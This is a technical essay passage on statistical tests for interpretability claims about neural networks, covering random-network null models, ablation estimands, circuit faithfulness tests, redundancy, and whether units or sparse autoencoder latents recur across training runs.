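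Automatically written labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder were scored with a method from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, in which a language model judges from the label alone whether highlighted words in a passage activated the latent. For the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped.

The score carries some information, because it was close to chance in a further control. In that control, the trained network received new random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different vector each time it occurred. A random network with fixed embeddings preserves the identity of each word, which is apparently enough for an autoencoder to find latents that are easy to label.

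The examples support this explanation. In the random networks, one latent was active on "trainers", another on "papers" and another on "tasks", while a latent from the trained network was active on phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over distinct tokens. This spread increased in later layers of the trained models but generally stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to label.

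So the labels of the random networks' latents can be correct. "This latent responds to the word 'trainers'" is a true claim about the latent's responses, even though the network has learned nothing. It would be wrong to present the latent as something the network learned, and a researcher could not detect that mistake from the average score.

Two earlier studies that Heap and colleagues discuss found clear differences between trained and random networks. One used single-layer transformers, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that random networks did relatively worse at smaller model sizes. The other used models trained on chess games. Heap and colleagues point out that useful ideas in chess, such as a knight fork, need not correspond to rare items in the input, as ideas in language often do to rare words.

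Their random models with weights redrawn to match the size of the trained weights were closer to the trained models on several measures than models with the original starting weights were. Comparing the trained models with the starting weights alone would therefore have exaggerated the effect of training.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which contains the directions that rebuild the activations. They tested three restricted versions:

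- a frozen decoder, with random directions that never change;
- a frozen encoder, with random activation patterns except for the thresholds, which training can adjust;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions start at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the average label score was 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders and 0.88 for soft-frozen ones. Korznikov and colleagues also used the single best latent to predict a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. The ordinary autoencoder and the frozen decoder both had an accuracy of 0.70, and the frozen encoder reached 0.65 (guessing would give 0.50). This test is close to comparing the best latent with the best latent of a null model, and ordinary training gave almost no advantage. They note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

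They also conclude that the restricted versions match ordinary autoencoders on all the usual measures, but this conclusion depends heavily on the soft-frozen version. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough for one that starts perpendicular to a feature to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 reflects a great deal of learning.

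The fully frozen versions are better nulls, and they scored lower than ordinary autoencoders on some measures. Ordinary autoencoders explained 85 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 58 per cent for the frozen decoder and 60 per cent for the frozen encoder. On a test of editing facts, such as changing a city's country without changing its language, the ordinary version scored 0.72 to 0.74, the frozen decoder 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63. About 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents had label scores above 0.7, even though their activation patterns were largely random. A score of 0.7 for one latent is therefore weak evidence that it was learned in training, but the gaps in reconstruction and editing suggest that autoencoders do learn something in training.

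A synthetic test in the same paper shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering most of the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43 per cent.

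Neither study provides a p-value for a particular latent. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their main comparison with three seeds, but three null models cannot give a p-value below 0.25. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one specialised chip, so training the 19 null models needed to reach a p-value of 0.05 would take nine and a half days. That is practical for one important claim, but probably not for every layer of every model.

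### Is a random network too easy to beat?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that ruling out such artefacts is a minimal requirement. Training changes a network in many ways, and a unit could score higher than every random network for reasons unrelated to its label. If unit 37 responds to fur, it may separate dogs from furniture better than any unit in a random network does. The test would then reject the null hypothesis even though "dog detector" is the wrong label. Comparing the unit's activations on dogs and cats would be more informative than testing more random networks.

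Several incompatible explanations can also pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions, keeping them small enough to check every candidate explanation of certain kinds. In a network with two hidden layers of three units, they found many parts that reproduced its output perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of a single part. Two different algorithms also matched the network perfectly when the researchers intervened on its units. All of these explanations have the highest possible score, so we cannot choose between them by comparing their scores with those of random networks.

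This test can still catch real mistakes. BERT's sentiment probes failed it at every layer, and so did the average label scores of autoencoders on the larger Pythia models. A researcher could easily have published these results as evidence of what training had produced.

Comparing a unit with those in a random network matters when the claim is that the network learned to detect dogs, since an untrained network might contain an equally good unit. If someone only wants to use unit 37 to find dog pictures, it is enough that the unit does so reliably on new pictures.

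A stricter null for that claim would be a network trained on the same photographs except those of dogs. It would still have learned about fur, grass and legs, so outperforming it would be evidence that the dog pictures contributed something. The best-unit comparison works the same way with these networks, but a test at the 0.05 level would require training at least 19 of them.

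## Testing whether the output depends on a unit

A unit could separate pictures of dogs from other pictures better than all of these comparison networks and still have no effect on the output, because later layers may not use it. Testing whether the output depends on a unit therefore requires an intervention.

### The effect of an ablation

We run the network twice on each input, once unchanged and once with unit $j$'s activation replaced by some value $r$. The estimand is the average change,

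$$\mathrm{AE}_j(r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{h_j\leftarrow r}(x))-\ell(f(x))\big]$$

where $\ell$ is whatever we measure about the output, such as the loss or the score for "dog", and the average is over a chosen population of inputs. With $n$ independent inputs, a 95 per cent interval is $\bar D\pm1.96\,s_D/\sqrt n$, where $\bar D$ and $s_D$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes.

Using the same inputs for both runs makes the interval much narrower. Suppose a network classifies half of 1,000 pictures correctly, and ablating unit 37 makes 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.2. If we treated the two accuracies as coming from separate samples of pictures, the interval would run from −2.4 to 6.4 and we would miss the effect.

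### Choosing the replacement

The usual replacements are zero, the unit's mean activation, and its activation on another randomly chosen input (resampled ablation). In the small network, replacing the activation with $r$ changes the output by $a_j(r-h_j(x))$, so the average squared change has a simple formula. The table applies this formula to two units, each with an outgoing weight of 1. The steady unit's activation has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The rare unit's activation is 10 on 1 per cent of inputs and zero on the rest.

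| Replacement | Average squared change | Steady unit | Rare unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $a_j^2(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$ | 101 | 1.00 |
| Mean | $a_j^2\sigma^2$ | 1 | 0.99 |
| Resampled | $2a_j^2\sigma^2$ | 2 | 1.98 |

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation. Without the squares, the average change under mean or resampled ablation would be zero, because increases and decreases in the output cancel. Under zero ablation, the steady unit looks a hundred times as important as the rare one, but most of its measured effect comes from a constant contribution that a bias could supply. Under mean or resampled ablation, the two units look about equally important. So the claim "the output depends on unit 37" is incomplete unless we specify what replaces the activation.

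These formulas don't apply to deep networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed increasing numbers of units from image classifiers and found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation. This may be because many units are zero on most inputs, so they rarely take their mean value. Setting them to the mean could then give later layers combinations of activations that never occurred in training.

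Resampled ablation uses only values that the unit takes on actual inputs, but the result depends on which inputs supply them. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) take the values from a matched prompt. To study how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", they use activations from the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973. This removes only the information about the starting year. Activations from an unrelated sentence would also remove the information that the sentence is about a war.

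### Comparing with similar units

With enough inputs, almost any unit's effect will be statistically significant, as will almost any response. A more informative test is whether ablating unit 37 has a larger effect than ablating other units. Randomly chosen units are a weak comparison, though, because setting an inactive unit to zero changes nothing, and a typical sparse autoencoder latent is inactive on nearly every input. A latent that is active on 40 per cent of dog pictures will therefore affect the "dog" score more than most random latents, even if it responds to grass rather than to dogs.

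A fairer control matches units on how often and how strongly they are active:

1. Choose the pictures on which to measure the effect, such as new pictures of dogs.
2. For each unit in the layer, record the share of these pictures on which it is active, and its average activation when active multiplied by the length of its outgoing weights. (The product does not change when we rescale the unit.)
3. Take the 99 units closest to unit 37 on both measures.
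4. Ablate each of the 100 units separately and rank the drops in the "dog" score.

If only two of the matched units cause a drop at least as large, unit 37 ranks in the top three of 100. This would be a p-value of 0.03 if unit 37 were exchangeable with its controls under the null hypothesis, but matching on two measures can't guarantee that. The p-value is also invalid if someone picked unit 37 because it had the largest effect in the layer, even if the test uses new pictures. If the controls include near-copies of unit 37, they will have large effects too, so a middling rank does not show that the unit is unimportant.

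### Two sufficient pathways

Ablating a unit can also have no effect on the output even though the unit is part of the mechanism. In the earlier example, units $A$ and $B$ both copy an input $X$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output stays equal to $X$ unless we set both units to zero.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the possible explanations as circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that supposedly carry out a task. To evaluate a circuit, we set every component outside it to zero and compare the circuit's output with the full network's. If $X$ is 1 with probability $p$, the empty circuit is wrong with probability $p$, but the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ are never wrong.

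A preference for small circuits leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tied because the network is symmetric in the two units. Swapping the names $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged but turns circuit $\{A\}$ into circuit $\{B\}$. Any score or prior that treats the two units alike must therefore give both circuits the same value, and breaking the tie by name would not be evidence for either circuit.

Intervening on one unit at a time distinguishes between the candidate circuits. The table shows the outputs for $X=0$ and $X=1$, in that order. If a circuit is correct, intervening on a unit outside it should have no effect.

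| Intervention | Full network | $\{A\}$ | $\{B\}$ | $\{A,B\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Set $A$ to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only $\{A,B\}$ matches the full network in every row. If all five rows are equally likely, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. Adding interventions can rule out explanations that fitted perfectly before, but it cannot restore ones that failed.

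The replacement value matters here too. Zero ablation of $A$ alone doesn't change the output, but resampled ablation sometimes does, because when $X$ is 0 the replacement can be 1, which changes the output to 1. We know which interventions to try in this example, but in a large network the redundant pathways may differ from one input to the next. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding the right interventions as an open problem. According to the paper, we can identify a unit's average effect under a stated intervention but not whether the mechanism is located in that unit.

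### Ablating single units in image classifiers

Researchers disagreed for several years about whether units with clear labels matter more than others. Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's class selectivity, which is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the other classes. They then ablated each unit and recorded the rise in the loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a classifier of small colour photographs it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that selective units might even harm performance, and that studying them could mislead researchers.

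Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that averaging accuracy over all classes hides most of the effect of ablating a unit. In a scene classifier, ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a fall of 23 points in one class changes overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. More than half of the units in the same layer lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class when ablated. A unit's selectivity predicted its largest drop in any class well, but again predicted the drop in overall accuracy poorly.

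The largest drop among 365 classes would be sizeable even if ablation only changed answers at random. Suppose an ablation turns 5 per cent of pictures from right to wrong and another 5 per cent from wrong to right. With 200 test pictures per class, the worst-hit class would typically lose between 6 and 7 points by chance. The youth hostel drop is far larger than this, but a drop of 10 points would be weaker evidence than it seems. Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions, scoring each on its worst class too, and the drops for single units were larger.

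They then removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect. However, the random units were not matched for activity, and the search apparently used the same pictures as the final measurement, so the gap probably overstates how much more the class depends on the chosen units than on others.

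*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating a unit can show whether a trained network uses selectivity, but not whether the network needed to learn it. It also suggests that redundancy may explain why, in one earlier study, selective units seemed unimportant when removed one at a time, but selectivity seemed beneficial when many units were removed together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos instead penalized class selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective units, and in some cases did better without them. But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the data.

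These findings are consistent with the result for the bed unit, which came from ablation in one trained network, whereas the penalty experiments test what training can produce.

### When other units compensate

Training with dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each step, can encourage redundancy. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand dropout by copying information into several units, with just enough copies to survive the share removed. Their networks lost little training accuracy until the share of units ablated was about as large as the share dropout had removed in training. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to a layer, ablating any single unit in it caused much smaller drops in class accuracy than without dropout.

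Redundant units need not be active at the same time. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that ablating an important component of a language model may have little effect because later layers compensate, which they called the hydra effect. A small example shows how this can happen. Let $X$ be non-negative and

$$A=X,\qquad B=\mathrm{relu}(X-A),\qquad Y=A+B.$$

In the intact network, $B$ is always zero, so no probing set could show that it responds to anything. If we set $A$ to zero, $B$ becomes $X$ and the output does not change.

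We can measure what $A$ contributes in the intact network by setting it to zero while holding $B$ at its original value. The output then falls by $X$. This drop is the direct effect of $A$, whereas ordinary ablation measures its total effect, which is zero here. We need the direct effect to understand how the network normally computes $Y$, and the total effect to find out whether ablating $A$ would stop it from doing so.

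We can detect redundancy between two units by ablating both together and subtracting their separate effects from the joint effect. The difference is zero if their contributions add up, as they do for two copies in the one-layer network. It is not zero for $A$ and $B$ here, or for the two pathways above. However, a layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, and checking pairs would miss a function that any one of three units can perform alone.

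### Testing circuits against random circuits

Shi and colleagues developed tests for whole circuits. In their work, a circuit is a set of connections between the larger components of a language model, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. They measure a circuit's faithfulness by the average squared difference between its score on a task and the full model's score. A lower value means the circuit is more faithful.

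Their sufficiency test compares a candidate circuit $C^*$ with random circuits $C^r$, built from random paths through the model. The null hypothesis is

$$\Pr\big(F(C^*)<F(C^r)\big)<q^*$$

where $F$ is the faithfulness score and $q^*$ is 0.9. In words, the candidate is more faithful than fewer than 90 per cent of random circuits. The statistic is the number of random circuits that the candidate beats. With 100 random circuits and a beating probability of exactly 0.9, this number has a binomial distribution, so the candidate has to beat at least 96 of them to pass at the 0.05 level.

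They tested four published circuits and two artificial ones that they knew to be correct. The published circuits for repeating an earlier sequence (induction) and completing a program's documentation (docstring) were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent of the model. The published circuits for naming the right person and choosing a later year were more faithful even than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model.

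The same circuits did poorly on three stricter tests. The first checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. The second checks whether the model's scores with the circuit removed are independent of the full model's scores. The third checks for unnecessary connections in the circuit. It compares the effect of removing each connection with that of removing one from a randomly added path, which is presumably useless and so serves as a control, much like the matched units. The artificial circuits passed all three tests.

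| Circuit | Share of inputs on which it beats the full model | p-value for independence after removal | Unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% | 0.67 | none found |
| Naming the right person | 24% | 0.01 | about 20% |
| Choosing a later year | 7% | below 0.001 | about 50% |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | disputed |

The last entry is "disputed" because the paper's main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections differ significantly from useless ones.

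A circuit passes the first two tests if we fail to reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the tests miss real differences. Of the four circuits, only the induction circuit passed the independence test, and its dataset had just 40 sequences.

They also compared the damage from removing each circuit with that from removing random parts of the model. When they replaced the removed parts' activations with those from matched prompts, removing two of the circuits did more harm than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation, so they advise against judging a circuit by removal alone.

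### A circuit of one unit

The claim that unit 37 alone does a job proposes a circuit with one unit. To test sufficiency, we would keep unit 37, replace the activations of the other 999 units in its layer, and compare the result with keeping a different single unit. A unit that is more faithful than 98 per cent of the others passes about 95 per cent of the time. About 20 units in the layer are at least that faithful, so most of them could pass as "the" circuit. Since there are only 999 alternatives, we could try them all and report unit 37's rank by faithfulness.

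Even the top-ranked unit would almost certainly fail the first strict test, since a layer with only one working unit will rarely match the full network. A unit can also fail a removal test because another unit can replace it. If units 37 and 38 can each do the job alone, removing only unit 37 changes nothing, and it may do less damage than removing a random unit. Either unit can then pass the sufficiency test, but they pass a removal test only when removed together.

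The binomial p-value also accounts only for the random choice of comparison circuits. Both faithfulness scores are computed on the same fixed prompts, and a different set of prompts could reverse a close comparison. To account for this too, we would have to resample the prompts.

### How many explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues' exhaustive search of tiny networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also shows that many explanations can fit the same network. Their network with two hidden layers of three units computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. On average, they could assign logical operations such as AND and OR to a circuit's units in 536 ways consistent with the activations, which gives about 45,500 assignments in total. They also took two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to locate them in the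 network that passed every intervention test.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had exactly one. Another network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree in practice. Adding one harmless connection to a working circuit is enough for it to count as a second circuit, and apart from some added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs on which explanations can differ. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added functions, up to about four. A language model has to perform far more functions than that, which may reduce the number of explanations, but it also has far more units,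 which could increase it.

With a limited sample of inputs, the method may also return a different circuit for each new sample. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues describe circuit discovery as estimating an average importance score for each component, then selecting components by a rule such as a threshold. A tiny error in a score can change which components are selected. For example, if we keep the ten highest-scoring units, and the tenth and eleventh have equal true effects, each will be in the circuit for about half of all samples.

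Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish this resampling variance, which their discovery method CEAP substantially reduces, from two other kinds. Rephrasing variance is the change in the discovered circuit when prompts are reworded, and they attribute it to the model using different circuits for different templates. A larger sample from one template cannot remove it, so a claim based on one template applies only to that template. The third kind is variation across inputs in how well a fixed circuit matches the model. They consider this mostly harmless, because extremely poor scores often result from how researchers define the score.

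### Does the explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control what the network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a broadly similar view, treating explanations as useful models for a stated purpose. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute over DAS, a method that searches a network for the variables of a proposed algorithm. Critics objected that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders of DAS answered that its explanations still allow prediction and control.

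This reply is reasonable if the remaining explanations make the same predictions for the intended use. With two sufficient pathways, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ both predict the output on every ordinary input, so someone who wants to monitor the behaviour can read either unit. But someone who believes $\{A\}$ and ablates $A$ will fail to remove the behaviour, because $B$ still produces it. Predicting the output doesn't guarantee being able to control it, and neither does success with a different intervention. For example, setting $A$ to 1 reliably turns the output on, even though setting it to 0 does not turn it off.

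In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider uniqueness more important because they want explanations to be true as well as useful. They describe two research groups that published inconsistent explanations of the same model on the same task. To choose between such explanations, they recommend criteria from the philosophy of science, including simplicity and success on data that researchers didn't have when they devised the explanation. Simplicity can't distinguish $\{A\}$ from $\{B\}$, and it didn't single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues. New data can help, but only if they include interventions for which the explanations predict different results.

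The most relevant test for someone who wants to stop a network from recognising dogs is to ablate unit 37 and check whether the network fails to recognise dogs in new pictures. If the network still recognises them, the unit may still be part of the mechanism, and the next step is to ablate it together with the units that become more active when it is ablated.

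## Whether the same unit or feature returns when training is repeated

Suppose ablating unit 37 and the units that compensate for it stops the network from recognising dogs in new pictures. We can then control this network, but we don't know whether other training runs would produce such a unit. When we test a claim about what training produces, each run counts as one observation, no matter how many pictures we show the trained network.

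Let $p$ be the probability that a new run produces the unit. If all 5 runs contain it, the one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound on $p$ solves $p^5=0.05$, which gives $p=0.55$. If only 4 of the 5 contain it, the bound falls to 0.34. If all 10 of 10 runs contain it, the bound is 0.74. A bound of at least 0.90 requires 29 runs that all contain the unit.

These bounds apply to a feature that we specified before looking at the runs. If we found an interesting feature in the first run and then searched for it in four others, the first run doesn't count, because we chose the feature from what we found there. If all four of the other runs contain the feature, the bound is 0.47.

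### Finding the counterpart

Unit 37 of one run shares only its number with unit 37 of another, so we first have to decide which units correspond. This takes three choices:

1. **A measure of similarity.** For units in two networks, we run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the activations. For two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same network, we can instead use the cosine similarity between their latents' directions. Cosines don't work across separately trained networks, because coordinate 12 of one layer has nothing to do with coordinate 12 of the other.
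2. **A rule for forming pairs.** Best match pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other network, even if another unit has already taken it. One-to-one assignment uses each unit once and maximises the total similarity.
3. **A threshold** above which a pair counts as the same.

The pairing rule matters when units are redundant. Suppose units A1 and A2 in the first network are near-copies, and their correlations with two units in the second network are:

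| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

Best match pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B1 and leaves A2 with B2, at a correlation of 0.30, so A2 seems to have no counterpart. Best match suits the claim that every run produces at least one dog unit, while one-to-one assignment suits the claim that two runs produce the same set of units. (For layers of different widths, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses a soft version of one-to-one assignment, in which a unit can divide its weight among several partners.)

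### How good a match to expect by chance

The best of many candidates will look similar even if none is related. On $n$ independent inputs, the correlation between two unrelated units has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$, and the largest of $N$ such correlations is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 candidates and 1,000 inputs, the formula gives 0.14 for the highest correlation expected by chance, slightly above the actual average of about 0.12. The same reasoning applies to directions, with the number of dimensions in place of $n$. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the highest cosine similarity with a given direction is about 0.15, so the usual threshold of 0.7 is far above chance.

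Using more inputs makes chance correlations between units negligible, but two networks that process the same text can have correlated units even if they share no unit. For example, if the layers being compared both contain information about whether the text is computer code, many units in each layer will carry some of that information, and the best-matching pair may be fairly well correlated.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore compare the best match with the best match in a rotated copy of the other network's layer. The rotated copy has the same information but arbitrary axes. For unit $i$, the excess correlation is

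$$\max_j r(h_i,h'_j)-\max_j r\big(h_i,(Rh')_j\big)$$

where $r$ is the correlation, $h'$ is the other network's activation vector and $R$ is a random matrix that approximately rotates it. If the other layer has 4,096 uncorrelated units of equal spread and one is an exact copy of unit $i$, the first term is 1 and the second is about 0.06. If the information is instead spread evenly over all 4,096 units, both terms are small and the excess is close to zero.

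A fixed threshold on the excess can reject a unit that has an exact copy in the other network. For example, such a unit would fail a threshold of 0.5 if its rotated baseline were 0.55. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also points out that the baseline may grow with model size. Larger models could then appear to share fewer units even if the matches were just as good.

### Units that several networks share

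*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was an early comparison of four AlexNet networks trained from different random starting weights. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.7 to 58.8 per cent, but 17 per cent of the units in the first layer of one network had no match in another with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37 per cent in the second layer, 63 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 75 in the fifth.

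Li and colleagues then tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of a few units in the other network. This took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks learn common subspaces but not the same directions within them. Their evidence comes mostly from the first two layers, because predictions in the later layers were poor even with every unit available.

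Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens of text to compare units across five training runs of the language model GPT2-medium. They called a unit universal if its excess correlation, averaged over the other four runs, was above 0.5. In the run they examined, only 1,253 of the 98,304 units (1.3 per cent) were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160m and 4.2 per cent in GPT2-small. Universal units usually had clear roles, such as responding to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text.

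With only four other runs, some units could be selected as universal by chance. If every unit had a 30 per cent chance of recurring in any given run, about 800 of the 98,304 would recur in all four. However, the gap between a universal unit's best correlation in its highest run and in its lowest run averaged only 0.105. This suggests that these units recur reliably, although four runs are too few to put a high lower bound on the probability for any one of them.

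Nandan, Chou and colleagues followed five runs of GPT-2 small through training in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025). With the threshold for excess correlation set at 0.5, the share of universal units rose from 4.7 per cent after 100,000 steps to 5.7 per cent after 300,000. The threshold mattered more than the extra training. After 300,000 steps, the share was 11.3 per cent at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 per cent at 0.6. The models appear to be the same five that Gurnee and colleagues used, so this is not independent evidence about new training runs.

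Nandan and colleagues also reported that ablating all the universal units changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the other units had a minimal effect. This is surprising, because the other units make up about 94 per cent of the total. Nandan and colleagues describe these units as controls, so they may have ablated only a sample of them. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal units tend to have large weights, so a fairer comparison would match the two groups on weight size and activity.

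*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares whole layers instead of counting shared units. It reports that the models' own axes matched better than randomly rotated ones on every type of grammar test, but only by 0.003 to 0.045. We would expect a slight average advantage like this if a small minority of units recur and the rest do not.

This is evidence against the idea that runs learn the same features and differ mainly in which unit represents each one. If that were true of GPT-2, almost every unit would have a close match in each of the other runs. The runs could still share features that each network spreads differently over several units.

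Networks can also agree for reasons other than learning. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained vision networks shared dimensions far more than chance would predict, presumably because similar architectures were processing the same images. These dimensions were very different from the ones that trained networks learn. Before claiming that training produces a recurring feature, we therefore need to check that the feature doesn't also recur among untrained networks.

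### Training the autoencoder again

With sparse autoencoders, we can repeat training using less compute by leaving the network unchanged and training a new autoencoder on the same activations from a different random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same data in the same order. They matched latents one-to-one between autoencoders, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

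Two autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Two with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent. Matching each latent to its best match instead of using one-to-one assignment made almost no difference. On Pythia 160M, overlap was lower for autoencoders with more latents or more latents active at once, and higher after longer training.

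Many of the unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a standard test. The latent assigned to it in the other autoencoder responded to fragments inside longer words. The label described the first latent accurately, but someone who trained only the second autoencoder would not have found that latent.

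Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, and about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one of them. Those latents might still appear in further runs. A latent missing from the other eight autoencoders could still have a probability of recurring as high as 0.31, at one-sided 95 per cent confidence.

In other autoencoders, far fewer latents return when training is repeated. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counts only pairs in which each latent is the other's best match, again with a threshold of 0.7, and finds that 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of latents qualify. This rule is stricter than best match alone, but Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that the pairing rule has little effect. The models and training settings probably matter more.

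### Ninety-six autoencoders on one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained enough autoencoders to estimate how often each individual latent recurs. Their main experiment used 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each, all trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 and differing only in their starting weights. For latent $i$ of one chosen run, the stability estimate is

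$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big[\max_j\cos\big(v_i,v_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big]$$

where $v_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $v_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in run $k$. This is simply the share of the other runs that contain a match. If a latent has no match in any of the 95, its probability of recurring is at most 0.03, again at 95 per cent confidence.

The average $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. About half were stable (recurring in at least 95 per cent of runs), and up to 10 per cent were unstable (recurring in at most 5 per cent). Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at around 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. It also varied between layers of GPT-2, from 22 per cent in layer 4 to 3 per cent in layer 10.

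Unstable latents had little effect on the output. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues more than compensated by setting four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to zero. They then replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction from the remaining latents. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Because they removed latents in random groups, the result is about typical unstable latents, and a few could still matter.

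The two groups' labels also differed. Labels for unstable latents often described spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while stable latents had labels such as "so as to" and similar phrases expressing purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of unstable latents' labels and 11 per cent of stable latents' labels. The language model GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 latents into stable and unstable using only their labels.

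Stability was also better than label scores at distinguishing a trained network from an untrained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had high label scores, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

### The same plane with different directions

A latent can fail to recur even when every run finds the same structure. Suppose a layer represents the time of day as a position on a circle, so that its activations lie in a plane and point equally often in every direction. One autoencoder learns three latents, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three pointing at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct every point on the circle with at most two active latents, and the two sets are equally sparse on average. The highest cosine similarity between a latent in one set and a latent in the other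 is 0.5, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same plane.

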